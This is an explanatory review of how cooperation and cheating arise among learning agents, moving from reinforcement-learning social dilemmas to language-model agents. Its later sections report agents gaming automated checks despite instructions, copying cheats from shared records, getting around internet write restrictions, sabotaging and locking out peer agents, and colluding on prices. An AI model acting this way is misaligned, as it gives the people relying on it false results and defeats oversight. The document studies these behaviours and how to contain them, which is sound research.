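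Nearly all agents cooperated when reputation had a large weight in their reward. With a moderate weight, the grid settled into a checkerboard of cooperators with good reputations and defectors with bad ones. Those defectors kept exploiting their neighbours even though everyone's reputation was recorded.

In both studies, a good reputation is worth having even if no other agent responds to it. Xie and Szolnoki's agents also got some benefit from others, because contributors automatically invested more in groups whose organiser had a good reputation. But neither study isolates the case in which agents stop cheating only because others withdraw their help. Smit and Santos test this more cleanly, though with far fewer agents and no shared product.

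### Identifying the cheater

Reputation works only if agents can tell who did what. In Willis and colleagues' study, for example, the 512 users' strategies could not single out a cheater. A cheater that can return under a new name also escapes its record.

*Institutionalised Commitment and Its Origins* notes that close-knit communities can enforce agreements through reputation. From about 5,000 years ago, centralised states added third-party punishment backed by force. Where taxes fund enforcement, people can free-ride on it only by evading the tax.

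Policy inheritance is a further difficulty, because a reputation belongs to an agent and not to its policy. When a cheater reproduces, its copy behaves the same way but starts with no record of cheating. A group could let new agents inherit their parent's reputation, but this would also count against those that later learn to contribute. Alternatively, the group could judge only recent behaviour, as Vinitsky and colleagues' agents did. They could recognise a free-rider by its colour without knowing which agent it was, but only until it next did some work.

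## The case for changing how each agent learns and what it values

Sanctions and reputations depend on identifying cheaters and acting on what they did. A designer could instead change the agents themselves by giving them a stake in one another's rewards, making them more patient or having them account for how others learn. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* separates the question of how cooperation emerges among selfish agents that learn in the same way from that of how to design an agent that can cooperate with different ones. The distinction matters because a group of identical agents may cooperate well until one owner swaps in an ordinary selfish learner.

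### Guilt and envy

Behavioural economists explain some human generosity by inequity aversion, a dislike of earning either more or less than others. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, built this into reinforcement learners. Agent i, in a group of N, learns from the reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

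where rᵢ is its ordinary reward and the sums run over the other agents j. The α term is a penalty for being behind (envy), and the β term is a penalty for being ahead (guilt). Agents eat at different moments, so the formula compares running totals, e, in which older rewards gradually fade.

A small β can have a large effect because each reward stays in the fading totals for many steps. If the totals shrink by 5% per step, an apple worth 1 adds 20 to the agent's total, summed over all later steps. With β = 0.05, an agent that stays ahead of everyone therefore loses 1 in guilt, which cancels the apple's reward.

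In the public goods game, where an agent can compare payoffs directly, contributing is the better choice when

βx − α(1 − x) > 1 − k/n

where x is the share of the other members that contribute. Take a group of four with k = 2, β = 0.8 and no envy. An agent contributes if at least two of the other three do. One selfish agent can therefore cheat permanently and earn 2.5 per round, while the other three keep contributing and earn 1.5. If α is above 0.1, the three stop contributing as soon as one member cheats. The cheater then earns only 1, less than the 2 it would get if everyone contributed. Envy thus protects these agents from exploitation, but it also makes their cooperation easier to break.

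### What guilt and envy did in Clean Up and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in two games, Clean Up and Harvest. In both, an agent earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects, and it can give up 1 to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

In this version of Clean Up, waste can cover up to 40% of the river, and each episode starts with so much of it that no apples can grow until some agent cleans. In Harvest, an apple's chance of growing back depends on how many other apples are nearby:

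| Apples within two cells | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 5% | 20 steps |
| 2 | 2% | 50 steps |
| 1 | 0.5% | 200 steps |
| 0 | 0 | Never |

Ordinary learners did badly in both games. Guilt helped a great deal in Clean Up, where two of the five agents regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt by cleaning, because cleaning produces apples for the others. Envy did not help, because fining an agent for eating does little to teach it to clean.

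In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly when all five agents had it, but one envious agent among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable, by fining those who took too much. Envy gives an agent its own reason to punish, so it needs no extra reward for doing so. With α = 5, an agent loses 1.25 per step for every point by which another agent is ahead of it. Imposing a fine lowers its own reward by 1 but closes a gap of up to 50 points. However, the fines used up a large part of what the group gained.

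Guilt and envy help in large part because they arrive soon after an agent overharvests or neglects the river, whereas the damage to the harvest appears much later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed these signals, the signals stopped helping.

The researchers acknowledge that guilty agents are easy to exploit, and guilt worked only when much of the group felt it. An envious agent can defend itself, but its policing is subject to the second-order free-rider problem, so envy could disappear if agents reproduced according to how much they ate. Wang and colleagues' evolved reward networks survived selection only when similar agents played together or the whole group shared one network.

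### Valuing other agents' rewards

A simpler design adds a fraction w of each neighbour's reward to an agent's own. In the public goods game, an agent that values the rewards of its whole group this way contributes when w is above the threshold given earlier for assortment (1/3 for groups of four with k = 2). The agent counts a fraction of the benefit to others as its own, whereas assortment returns part of the benefit to contributors as actual reward.

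In Willis and colleagues' reward-sharing scheme, agents kept 29% of their own reward and weighted every other agent's reward about 41% as heavily as their own.

But sharing rewards makes learning harder. With w = 1, every agent learns from the group's total, which also varies with everyone else's choices. Contributing now raises an agent's reward instead of clearly lowering it, but the gain is hard to detect because the earlier calculation about noise applies to the whole benefit of contributing.

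These agents also contribute regardless of what the others do, so an owner gains by replacing one of them with a selfish learner, although everyone is worse off if all owners do so. Willis and colleagues' scheme avoids this problem if the group actually transfers the rewards, because a selfish learner then also keeps only 29% of what it harvests. But someone has to enforce the transfers, so the scheme becomes an institution and not just a change in what the agents value.

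Training on shared rewards also does not guarantee cooperation in other settings. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports how a model trained on collective rewards behaved in games outside its training. In a public goods game without punishment, the smaller Avalon-M1-Mini contributed 81% of its endowment after 100 training steps, 31% after 150 and about half after 200. All versions started generously, but with versions from step 150 onward, nobody contributed in the final round of 71% of games, compared with 23% at step 100. When players could punish one another, contributions stayed close to the maximum throughout training.

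### Valuing the future

Even a selfish agent can gain from cooperating if it is patient and cheating puts its own future rewards at risk. Barfuss, Donges and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Caring for the future can turn tragedy into comedy*, using a public goods game whose environment can collapse.

While the environment is prosperous, each of N agents chooses whether to contribute an amount c, and contributions are multiplied by f. Each defector adds q_c/N to the chance of collapse in that step. After a collapse, every agent receives a negative reward m at each step until the environment recovers, which happens with probability q_r per step whatever the agents do.

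Full cooperation is stable when a lone defector expects to lose more from a collapse than it gains immediately:

(q_c/N) × γ(R − m) / [1 − γ(1 − q_r)] > G

Here γ is the discount factor and R is the reward per step when all agents cooperate. G is the defector's average gain in the current step, after allowing for the chance that the environment collapses immediately.

*Supplementary Information for Collective Cooperative Intelligence* (Barfuss, 2024) gives an example with N = 2, f = 1.2, c = 5, m = −5, q_c = 0.2 and q_r = 0.01. Two cooperators get 1 each. A defector facing a cooperator has a 90% chance of getting 3 and a 10% chance of getting −5 because the environment collapses. The defector's expected payoff is 2.2, so the immediate gain from defecting, G, is 1.2. With a discount factor γ of 0.5, the expected future loss from defecting is 0.6, so defecting is better. With γ = 0.9, the loss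 is about 5, so cooperating is better.

In this example, joint cooperation becomes stable at a discount factor of 0.67. Above 0.91, an agent does better by cooperating even if its partner always defects, so there is no longer a dilemma. Between these values, joint cooperation and joint defection are both stable, and learners may settle on either.

Larger groups need much more patience, because each defector has less influence on the risk of collapse:

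| Number of agents | Lowest discount factor at which full cooperation is stable |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0.997 |
| 26 or more | None |

A more severe collapse can make up for this. Barfuss and colleagues found that as groups grow, the severity needed per agent approaches a fixed value that does not depend on how productive contributions are. With γ = 0.9 and the other settings unchanged, this value is about 2.7. In a group of 100, each agent would therefore have to lose about 270 per step after a collapse, compared with a cost of 5 for contributing.

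Where the condition holds, swapping in a selfish but patient learner does no harm, because cooperating serves its own interest. An impatient one would do damage, but its owner would suffer too. If one of the two agents in the example always defects while the other cooperates, the environment is degraded 91% of the time and the defector averages −4.3 per step instead of 1, so its owner has a good reason to switch back. The cooperator does even worse, averaging −4.8, so an agent that copies whoever earns more would copy the defector. Patience therefore protects cooperation better among individual learners than among copiers.

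Agents with a high discount factor, which gives future rewards more weight, may still fail to find the cooperative outcome. *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Barfuss and Meylahn, 2023) studied two learners in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found that a high discount factor, little exploration and small learning steps all helped them cooperate. In the farming simulation, agents also needed a high discount factor, but groups that were too large still failed to farm.

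### Taking account of how others learn

Ordinary learners treat the other agents as a fixed part of the environment. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method in which an agent takes into account how its own policy will change what another agent learns next.

Suppose agents 1 and 2 have policies with parameters θ₁ and θ₂, and V₁ and V₂ are their expected total rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ in the direction that most increases V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner first predicts the other agent's next learning step,

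Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ₂ and η is the step size. It then tries to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). Because Δθ₂ depends on θ₁, the learner can work out how a change in its own policy would redirect the other's learning. Its update, for its own step size δ, is approximately

δ [∇₁V₁ + η (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂].

A naive learner uses only the first term. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 benefits when agent 2 changes its policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how agent 1's policy affects the direction of that change.

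Suppose agent 1 can reward cooperation more reliably, but each unit of change lowers its immediate return by 0.5. Each unit also adds 2 to the gradient that pushes agent 2 toward cooperation, and each unit of extra cooperation by agent 2 raises agent 1's return by 3. A naive learner accounts only for the loss of 0.5. A LOLA learner also accounts for agent 2's learning step, of size η, so the net effect is −0.5 + 6η, which is positive when η is above 0.083.

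Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where two cooperators get −1 each and two defectors get −2 each. Pairs of LOLA learners played in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, cooperating at first and then repeating the other's last move. They averaged −1.06 per round, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98.

They also tested what happens when the two agents use different rules. This table gives an agent's average reward per round:

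| Its learning rule | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA learner |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 |

An owner gains by switching an agent from naive learning to LOLA, whichever rule the other agent uses. This protects against selfish learners much better than guilt does. A more elaborate learner that assumed its partner used LOLA gained no advantage, averaging −1.17 against a LOLA agent.

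LOLA was less reliable when agents had to infer each other's parameters from behaviour. In the Coin Game, an agent gets 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that agent loses 2. LOLA agents picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, and about 60% when they had to infer them. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour.

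LOLA also assumes that the other agent is naive, which is wrong when both use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without adapting to being shaped itself.

### Extortion that turns into cooperation

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, removed the need to read the other agent's parameters or assume how it learns. Their learning-aware agent plays a long series of episodes against the same partner and remembers all of them, so it can observe how the partner's behaviour changes.

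A naive partner updates its policy after each batch of parallel episodes, so an action in one episode can affect later rewards in all of them. The method credits each action with the remaining reward in its own episode, divided by the batch size, plus the average reward across the batch in all later rounds of play. An action that lowers the agent's immediate reward can then receive credit for making the partner more cooperative later.

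These agents learned to extort naive learners. They made cooperating the partner's best response but kept most of the benefit for themselves. When two extortionate agents met, each pushed the other to cooperate more, and mutual cooperation replaced extortion.

Cooperation lasted only when agents trained with both naive and learning-aware partners. The naive partners made it worthwhile to stop defecting and start extorting, and the learning-aware ones made it worthwhile to stop extorting and start cooperating. Groups of only learning-aware agents kept defecting against each other.

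The method also worked in a two-player version of Clean Up. Learning-aware agents divided the cleaning more evenly than agents trained with earlier methods, and knocked each other out of action less often. Naive partners did more of the cleaning, which is the reverse of the usual worry that a selfish learner will exploit cooperative ones. These partners still earned more than they did against agents trained with earlier methods.

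*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler way to get the same effect. The agents were sequence models, which can adapt to a partner during a game without changing their parameters. The agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning on 100-round games, half against other learners and half against fixed strategies drawn at random.

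The agents had to infer a partner's type of strategy from its moves, which made them adaptable and therefore open to extortion. Pairs of learners again moved from extortion to cooperation. Agents that trained only with other learners defected. Variety among partners was not enough by itself, since agents that were told who their partner was also defected because they no longer had to learn from its behaviour.

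### From two agents to many

*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) gives the LOLA update for any number of agents, but the experiments by Foerster, Meulemans, Weis and their colleagues all used pairs, where retaliation is easier than in larger groups.

In a public goods game, the number of agents that have to retaliate depends on the size of the group. A member that cheats once saves 1 − k/n. If m others respond by withholding their contributions for one round, the cheater loses mk/n. For a patient agent, cheating stops paying when

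m > n/k − 1.

To deter cheating when k = 2, at least two other agents have to respond in a group of four, and at least 32 in a group of 64. A single learning-aware agent is therefore not enough.

Agents can sustain cooperation if enough of them are conditional cooperators, which contribute only when enough others do. A selfish learner then has a reason to contribute, and its owner has no reason to prefer it to a conditional cooperator. But the agents must choose how much cheating to tolerate. If 64 agents contribute only as long as everyone does, cooperation can end when one agent explores not contributing. If they continue as long as at least 60 contribute, four agents can cheat permanently, and a single mistake by any of the other 60 can then end cooperation.

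## Cheating and its containment among language-model agents

Most of the agents described so far changed their behaviour by adjusting a neural network after each reward, or started with a copy of another agent's network. Agents built on large language models usually keep the same network throughout a task, and their behaviour changes because of what they read, such as instructions, messages from other agents and shared records of earlier work. They can pick up a way of cheating within minutes, even from an agent that runs on a different model.

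Research on how cheating spreads among language-model agents mostly concerns reward hacking, in which an agent passes an automated check without doing what the task requires. Reward hacking differs somewhat from free-riding, which limits how far the findings on small learners apply to language-model agents.

### Fooling a check and living off others

A free-rider depends on contributors, so it earns less once others free-ride too. An agent that exploits a flawed check passes whether or not other agents work honestly, so its reward does not fall as the cheat spreads. Free-riding harms other agents, but this kind of cheating may harm only the person who wanted the work, who gets a false result. Repairing the check stops the cheat for every agent at once, whereas agents can free-ride in a public goods game even when every rule works as intended.

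Language-model agents often don't learn to free-ride the way small learners do. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had small open models play a public goods game in groups of four for ten rounds. Of the 11 models with complete results, only one showed the decline in contributions that is usual among people, while seven contributed more by the end and three did not change. Paying to punish others, which tends to raise contributions among people, lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that could be compared. Contributions fell most in the models that spent the most on punishment.

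Larger models can be just as unresponsive to incentives. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six players 40 units each and ten rounds to pay a combined 120 into a shared pool. If the pool fell short, everyone lost their savings with probability p. Four of the five commercial models tested paid about an equal share whenever p was above zero. Four of the five also paid when p was zero and paying could not benefit them. Several models could correctly identify the choice with the higher expected payoff, but their contributions barely changed.

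Free-riding can still spread among such agents if people replace low earners with copies of high earners. Suppose five agents pay 20 each, the sixth pays 18, and p is 0.9. The pool is 2 short, so the five can expect to keep 2 units each and the sixth 2.2, although all six would have kept 20 if the sixth had paid its share. The sixth agent caused the failure, but it would be the one copied within this group because it has the highest expected earnings. When Huynh and colleagues simulated copying in a population of one group, it favoured the model that contributed least. In a population of 30 with random groups, agents could also copy members of groups that had reached the target, and copying favoured a model that paid exactly its share, provided the risk was moderate or high. But Willis and colleagues' 512 users, who also copied across groups, became more selfish when they played in larger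 groups.

Agents running on the same model may also make the same bad choice without copying one another. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes several cases in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that could communicate settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. This resembles the tragedy of the commons in the apple games, but these agents did not need thousands of episodes to learn to overuse the resource.

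### One hundred agents and 71 conjectures

In *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* (September 2026), Paglieri and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe a cheat spreading through a large group of agents. The researchers had set out to study collaboration, according to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*. They asked 100 agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. They told the agents not to try to get around the check and warned that cheaters would get zero credit.

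The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library. Whenever a proof passed the check, the system added it to the library for everyone to read. This made the library a public good, since each agent could learn from the others' proofs.

In the first 57 minutes, the agents properly solved 37 problems. One agent then found a flaw in the check. The system added its false proofs to the library along with the genuine ones, and agents looking for useful techniques learned the cheat instead. Within another 27 minutes, the group had "solved" the other 34 problems, about twice the earlier rate, even though the set included unproved conjectures.

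The agents fell into four groups:

| Group | Share of agents | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the cheat |
| Converts | 5% | Refused or hesitated at first, then cheated |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and objected |
| Unaware | 62% | Never noticed the cheat |

Most of the group stayed honest partly because they didn't know about the cheat. Of the 38 agents that did know, 14 (37%) used it.

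A first-come rule made cheating more attractive. The first accepted proof closed a problem permanently, so the unsolved problems were a common-pool resource, and each accepted false proof left fewer for other agents. Suppose an honest proof takes an hour and a false one takes a minute. If problems stayed open, the honest agent would still get credit after an hour. Under the first-come rule, it gets nothing if another agent's false proof is accepted in the meantime.

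This seems to have influenced the agents that switched to cheating. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, quotes the paper's explanation that hesitant agents switched after they saw honest work go to waste while cheaters took the credit. Some also saw false proofs enter the library without penalty and concluded that the threat in their instructions was a bluff. A rule without visible enforcement may therefore stop deterring agents as soon as one of them breaks it.

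### Why protest did not stop the cheating

The whistleblowers warned other agents in private and in public, reported the flaw and proposed fixes. Some demanded that the organisers take credit away from the cheaters and reopen the problems. But nobody monitored the complaint channel during the run, and the agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it.

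One whistleblower announced that it would stop proving theorems until the organisers dealt with the cheating. Withholding work can hurt a free-rider, but here it did not harm the cheaters and left them more problems to take. The protest exposed the cheaters, but their expected penalty remained zero.

The Next Web reports that the cheating recurred in independent runs, but a case study can't show how much the first-come rule, the library and the lack of enforcement each contributed. Researchers could find out by keeping problems open after the first proof in some runs and letting agents challenge library entries in others.

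Paglieri and colleagues argue that repairing each flaw is not enough, because agents can find new ones faster than they can be repaired. They draw on Ostrom's work on how communities govern shared resources, and recommend ways to settle disputes and penalties that increase with repeated offences. They also advise against cutting off communication, because the library that spread the cheat also let other agents detect it.

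Cutting agents off may not work. Clark describes agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's that were allowed to read the internet but not write to it. They found a way to post about 18,000 messages on a German wiki, where they shared answers and ways around their restrictions.

### What makes an agent copy a cheat

Controlled experiments can separate the causes that were confounded in DeepMind's case study. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 such experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents in total. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests and required them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code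 that failed the faulty test or by reporting the test, or it could cheat by making the test pass.

Unless noted otherwise, the results below are for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of each member's submissions. In the first round, while the record was still empty, 33% cheated. The increase came from one sentence in the team instructions telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did.

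In later rounds, 94% of agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This difference overstates the effect of exposure, because agents were not randomly assigned to see a cheat. Some problems probably tempt agents more than others, and a team working on such a problem is more likely both to have a cheat in its record and to cheat again.

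A later experiment avoided this difficulty by placing cheats in the record deliberately:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single example therefore produced most of the effect. This differs from conformity, which works against rare behaviour. It also differs from payoff-biased copying, because the agents' only sign of success was the label "accepted".

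Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test. Exposure to accepted cheats therefore doesn't make every model cheat, but the experiment doesn't show why this one didn't.

### Approval, rejection and a ready-made method

Vaid considers two explanations for the copying, and the results support both. An agent may see an accepted cheat as permission, or it may learn from the cheat a method that it would not otherwise have found or tried.

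Marking a recorded cheat as rejected makes cheating seem less acceptable, but later agents can still see how it was done. When the record was followed by a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, cheating fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record went on to cheat.

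In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the agents picked up the idea of the cheat rather than just copying its text. Agents were also more likely to cheat when they saw honest work failing. After seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty.

Vaid also looked for signs of permission in the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model. A probe, a simple detector trained on this activity, measured how closely it resembled the model's activity when told that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (explicit permission), an accepted cheat scored 0.49 and an unlabelled one 0.35. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this is weaker evidence than the effect of the labels on behaviour.

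### Warnings and their timing

Honest agents could reduce cheating by posting a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule. When one team member had cheated and the record had no labels, 61 of 80 agents cheated if there was no warning, compared with 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. After the same warning, 82% of agents cheated if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, but only 20% did if the cheat had no label. This may help explain why the whistleblowers in DeepMind's experiment had so little effect. The system accepted false proofs automatically, so its approval always came before any warning.

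The warning's placement also mattered. A note that an honest agent left in the record, above its own code, made almost no difference: 78 of 84 agents cheated with the note and 81 of 84 without it. Vaid suggests that systems should accept code only after it passes hidden tests, but let warnings reach the team before then. Removing rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

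### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw the previous round's code from six neighbours, without labels. Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that always submitted honest code. The honest agents posted warnings in some networks and stayed silent in others.

On the first problem, cheating in the silent networks rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings kept it at 12%. Agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest.

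The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents in each network that were free to choose. Most of the 11% that cheated at the outset must therefore have found the cheat themselves. These agents' neighbours could then copy them, so the cheat spread from many places at once.

All 3,055 agents that worked on the second problem Vaid used in these networks followed the rule. But each agent worked on only one problem, so this doesn't show that agents that had learned to cheat on the first problem stopped on the second. More likely, the second problem made cheating harder or less tempting.

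Vaid tested whether the habit of cheating lasts in a separate experiment. Agents first worked on a problem with either an accepted cheat in view or an empty record, then moved to a new problem with an empty record in the same conversation. Of those that had seen the cheat, 70% cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of the others. Most of this difference disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Fresh agents cheated 39% of the time if the first agent had seen the cheat and 32% if it had not.

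### When a cheat spreads and when it dies out

Enough honest work can stop a cheat from spreading. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) worked out the condition for this in a chain of programming agents, where each agent reads k submissions from the one before. All the submissions have passed an automated check, but a few are cheats.

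If a small share x of them are cheats, the chance that the next agent sees one is about kx. Let θ be the probability that it then submits a cheat itself, and u the probability that an agent that sees no cheats solves the task. The share of cheats among the next agent's passing submissions is about kθx/u, so the cheat spreads when

R = kθ/u > 1.

Cheating spreads less easily among skilled agents because they fill the record with honest solutions. Suppose each agent reads five submissions and, when one of them is a cheat, copies it 10% of the time. If agents can solve 80% of tasks properly, R is about 0.63 and the cheat dies out. If they can solve only 25% because the tasks are harder, R is 2 and the share of cheats doubles at each step while it is small.

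The formula assumes that agents cheat only after seeing a cheat, which was not true of Vaid's teams. If new cheats keep appearing, a value of R below 1 limits cheating but does not eliminate it. With R at 0.63 and new cheats making up 1% of submissions at each step, cheating levels off at a little under 3%.

Hu and colleagues took code from small open models that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning and showed it to other agents without this training. On hard tasks, cheating sometimes persisted or grew after the original cheater had left the chain. Agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro added comments that justified one of the cheats, and these comments became more persuasive at later steps.

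The models differed greatly in how often they cheated, but no company's models cheated less in both studies. After reading five submissions from one of the trained cheaters, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 74% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 almost never did. In Vaid's experiments, OpenAI's models copied and Claude Opus 5.5 refused. The two studies used different tasks and model versions, so a model's behavior in one is a poor predictor of its behavior elsewhere. GPT-5.5 also cheated more once it had failed the check and could try again.

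Some agents could favour cheaters without cheating themselves. When Hu and colleagues had an agent assign tasks to programmers based partly on their past pass rates, it often gave the trained cheater more tasks than it gave an honest version of the same model. This resembles inheritance by reward, since the cheater gets more work and its code reaches more agents.

Separate reviewing agents blocked most cheats, but most reviewers let more through when they knew the code had passed the automated check. The check's approval can therefore mislead reviewers as well as copiers. The strictest reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions, which would slow honest work.

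### Agents with the power to enforce

Giving agents the means to stop one another can also backfire. Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model conflicting instructions to rewrite one program, each in a different programming language. The agents did not know about one another at first, but they soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. Some used their control over the shared machine to lock the others out.

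In the DeepMind experiment, whistleblowers could identify cheaters but could not stop them. Anthropic's agents had the opposite problem. They could stop other agents, but they used that power against agents that were only following instructions. The apple-harvesting agents made the same mistake when they learned to remove restrained rivals as well as greedy ones. The power to exclude others therefore protects cooperation only if agents use it against cheaters.

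Some groups of agents worked out on their own that their instructions conflicted, removed their sabotage, and either agreed on a truce or asked a human to decide. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas in most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or didn't end. But more capable agents weren't always less aggressive, as Mythos models often locked the others out before negotiating.

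Agents can also cooperate at other people's expense. When Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers, the agents used a private channel to agree on minimum prices by the third round. Without a direct channel, they still matched one another's prices using a public list. A seller that undercut the others would be cheating the other sellers, but its customers would benefit. Anthropic notes that agents lack the reputations and courts that people rely on to settle such conflicts.

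### Reading a cheat and inheriting one

The experiments on reward hacking test exposure, approval and warnings, all of which affect an agent through what it reads. They don't test inheritance across generations of training, which would be the closest parallel to the farming simulation. Hu and colleagues' original cheaters learned their behaviour through training, but the agents that copied them were not trained on what they read. Vaid's agents also had fixed networks, and a new agent given only written notes was barely more likely to cheat than usual.

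Cheats could still reach later agents through stored text or training data. The agent that found the flaw in DeepMind's experiment saved it in its own memory for future runs. If a developer trained a new model on a team's accepted work, the examples would include false solutions, and the model might cheat even with an empty record.

Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same team's accepted work, with the cheats removed from one copy's training set. Both copies would then work alone on new problems. If the copy trained on the unfiltered set cheated more, researchers could use its accepted work to train the next generation and see whether cheating increased again. Repeating the experiment with training examples chosen at random instead of by acceptance would show how much of any increase came from rewarding work that passed the check.
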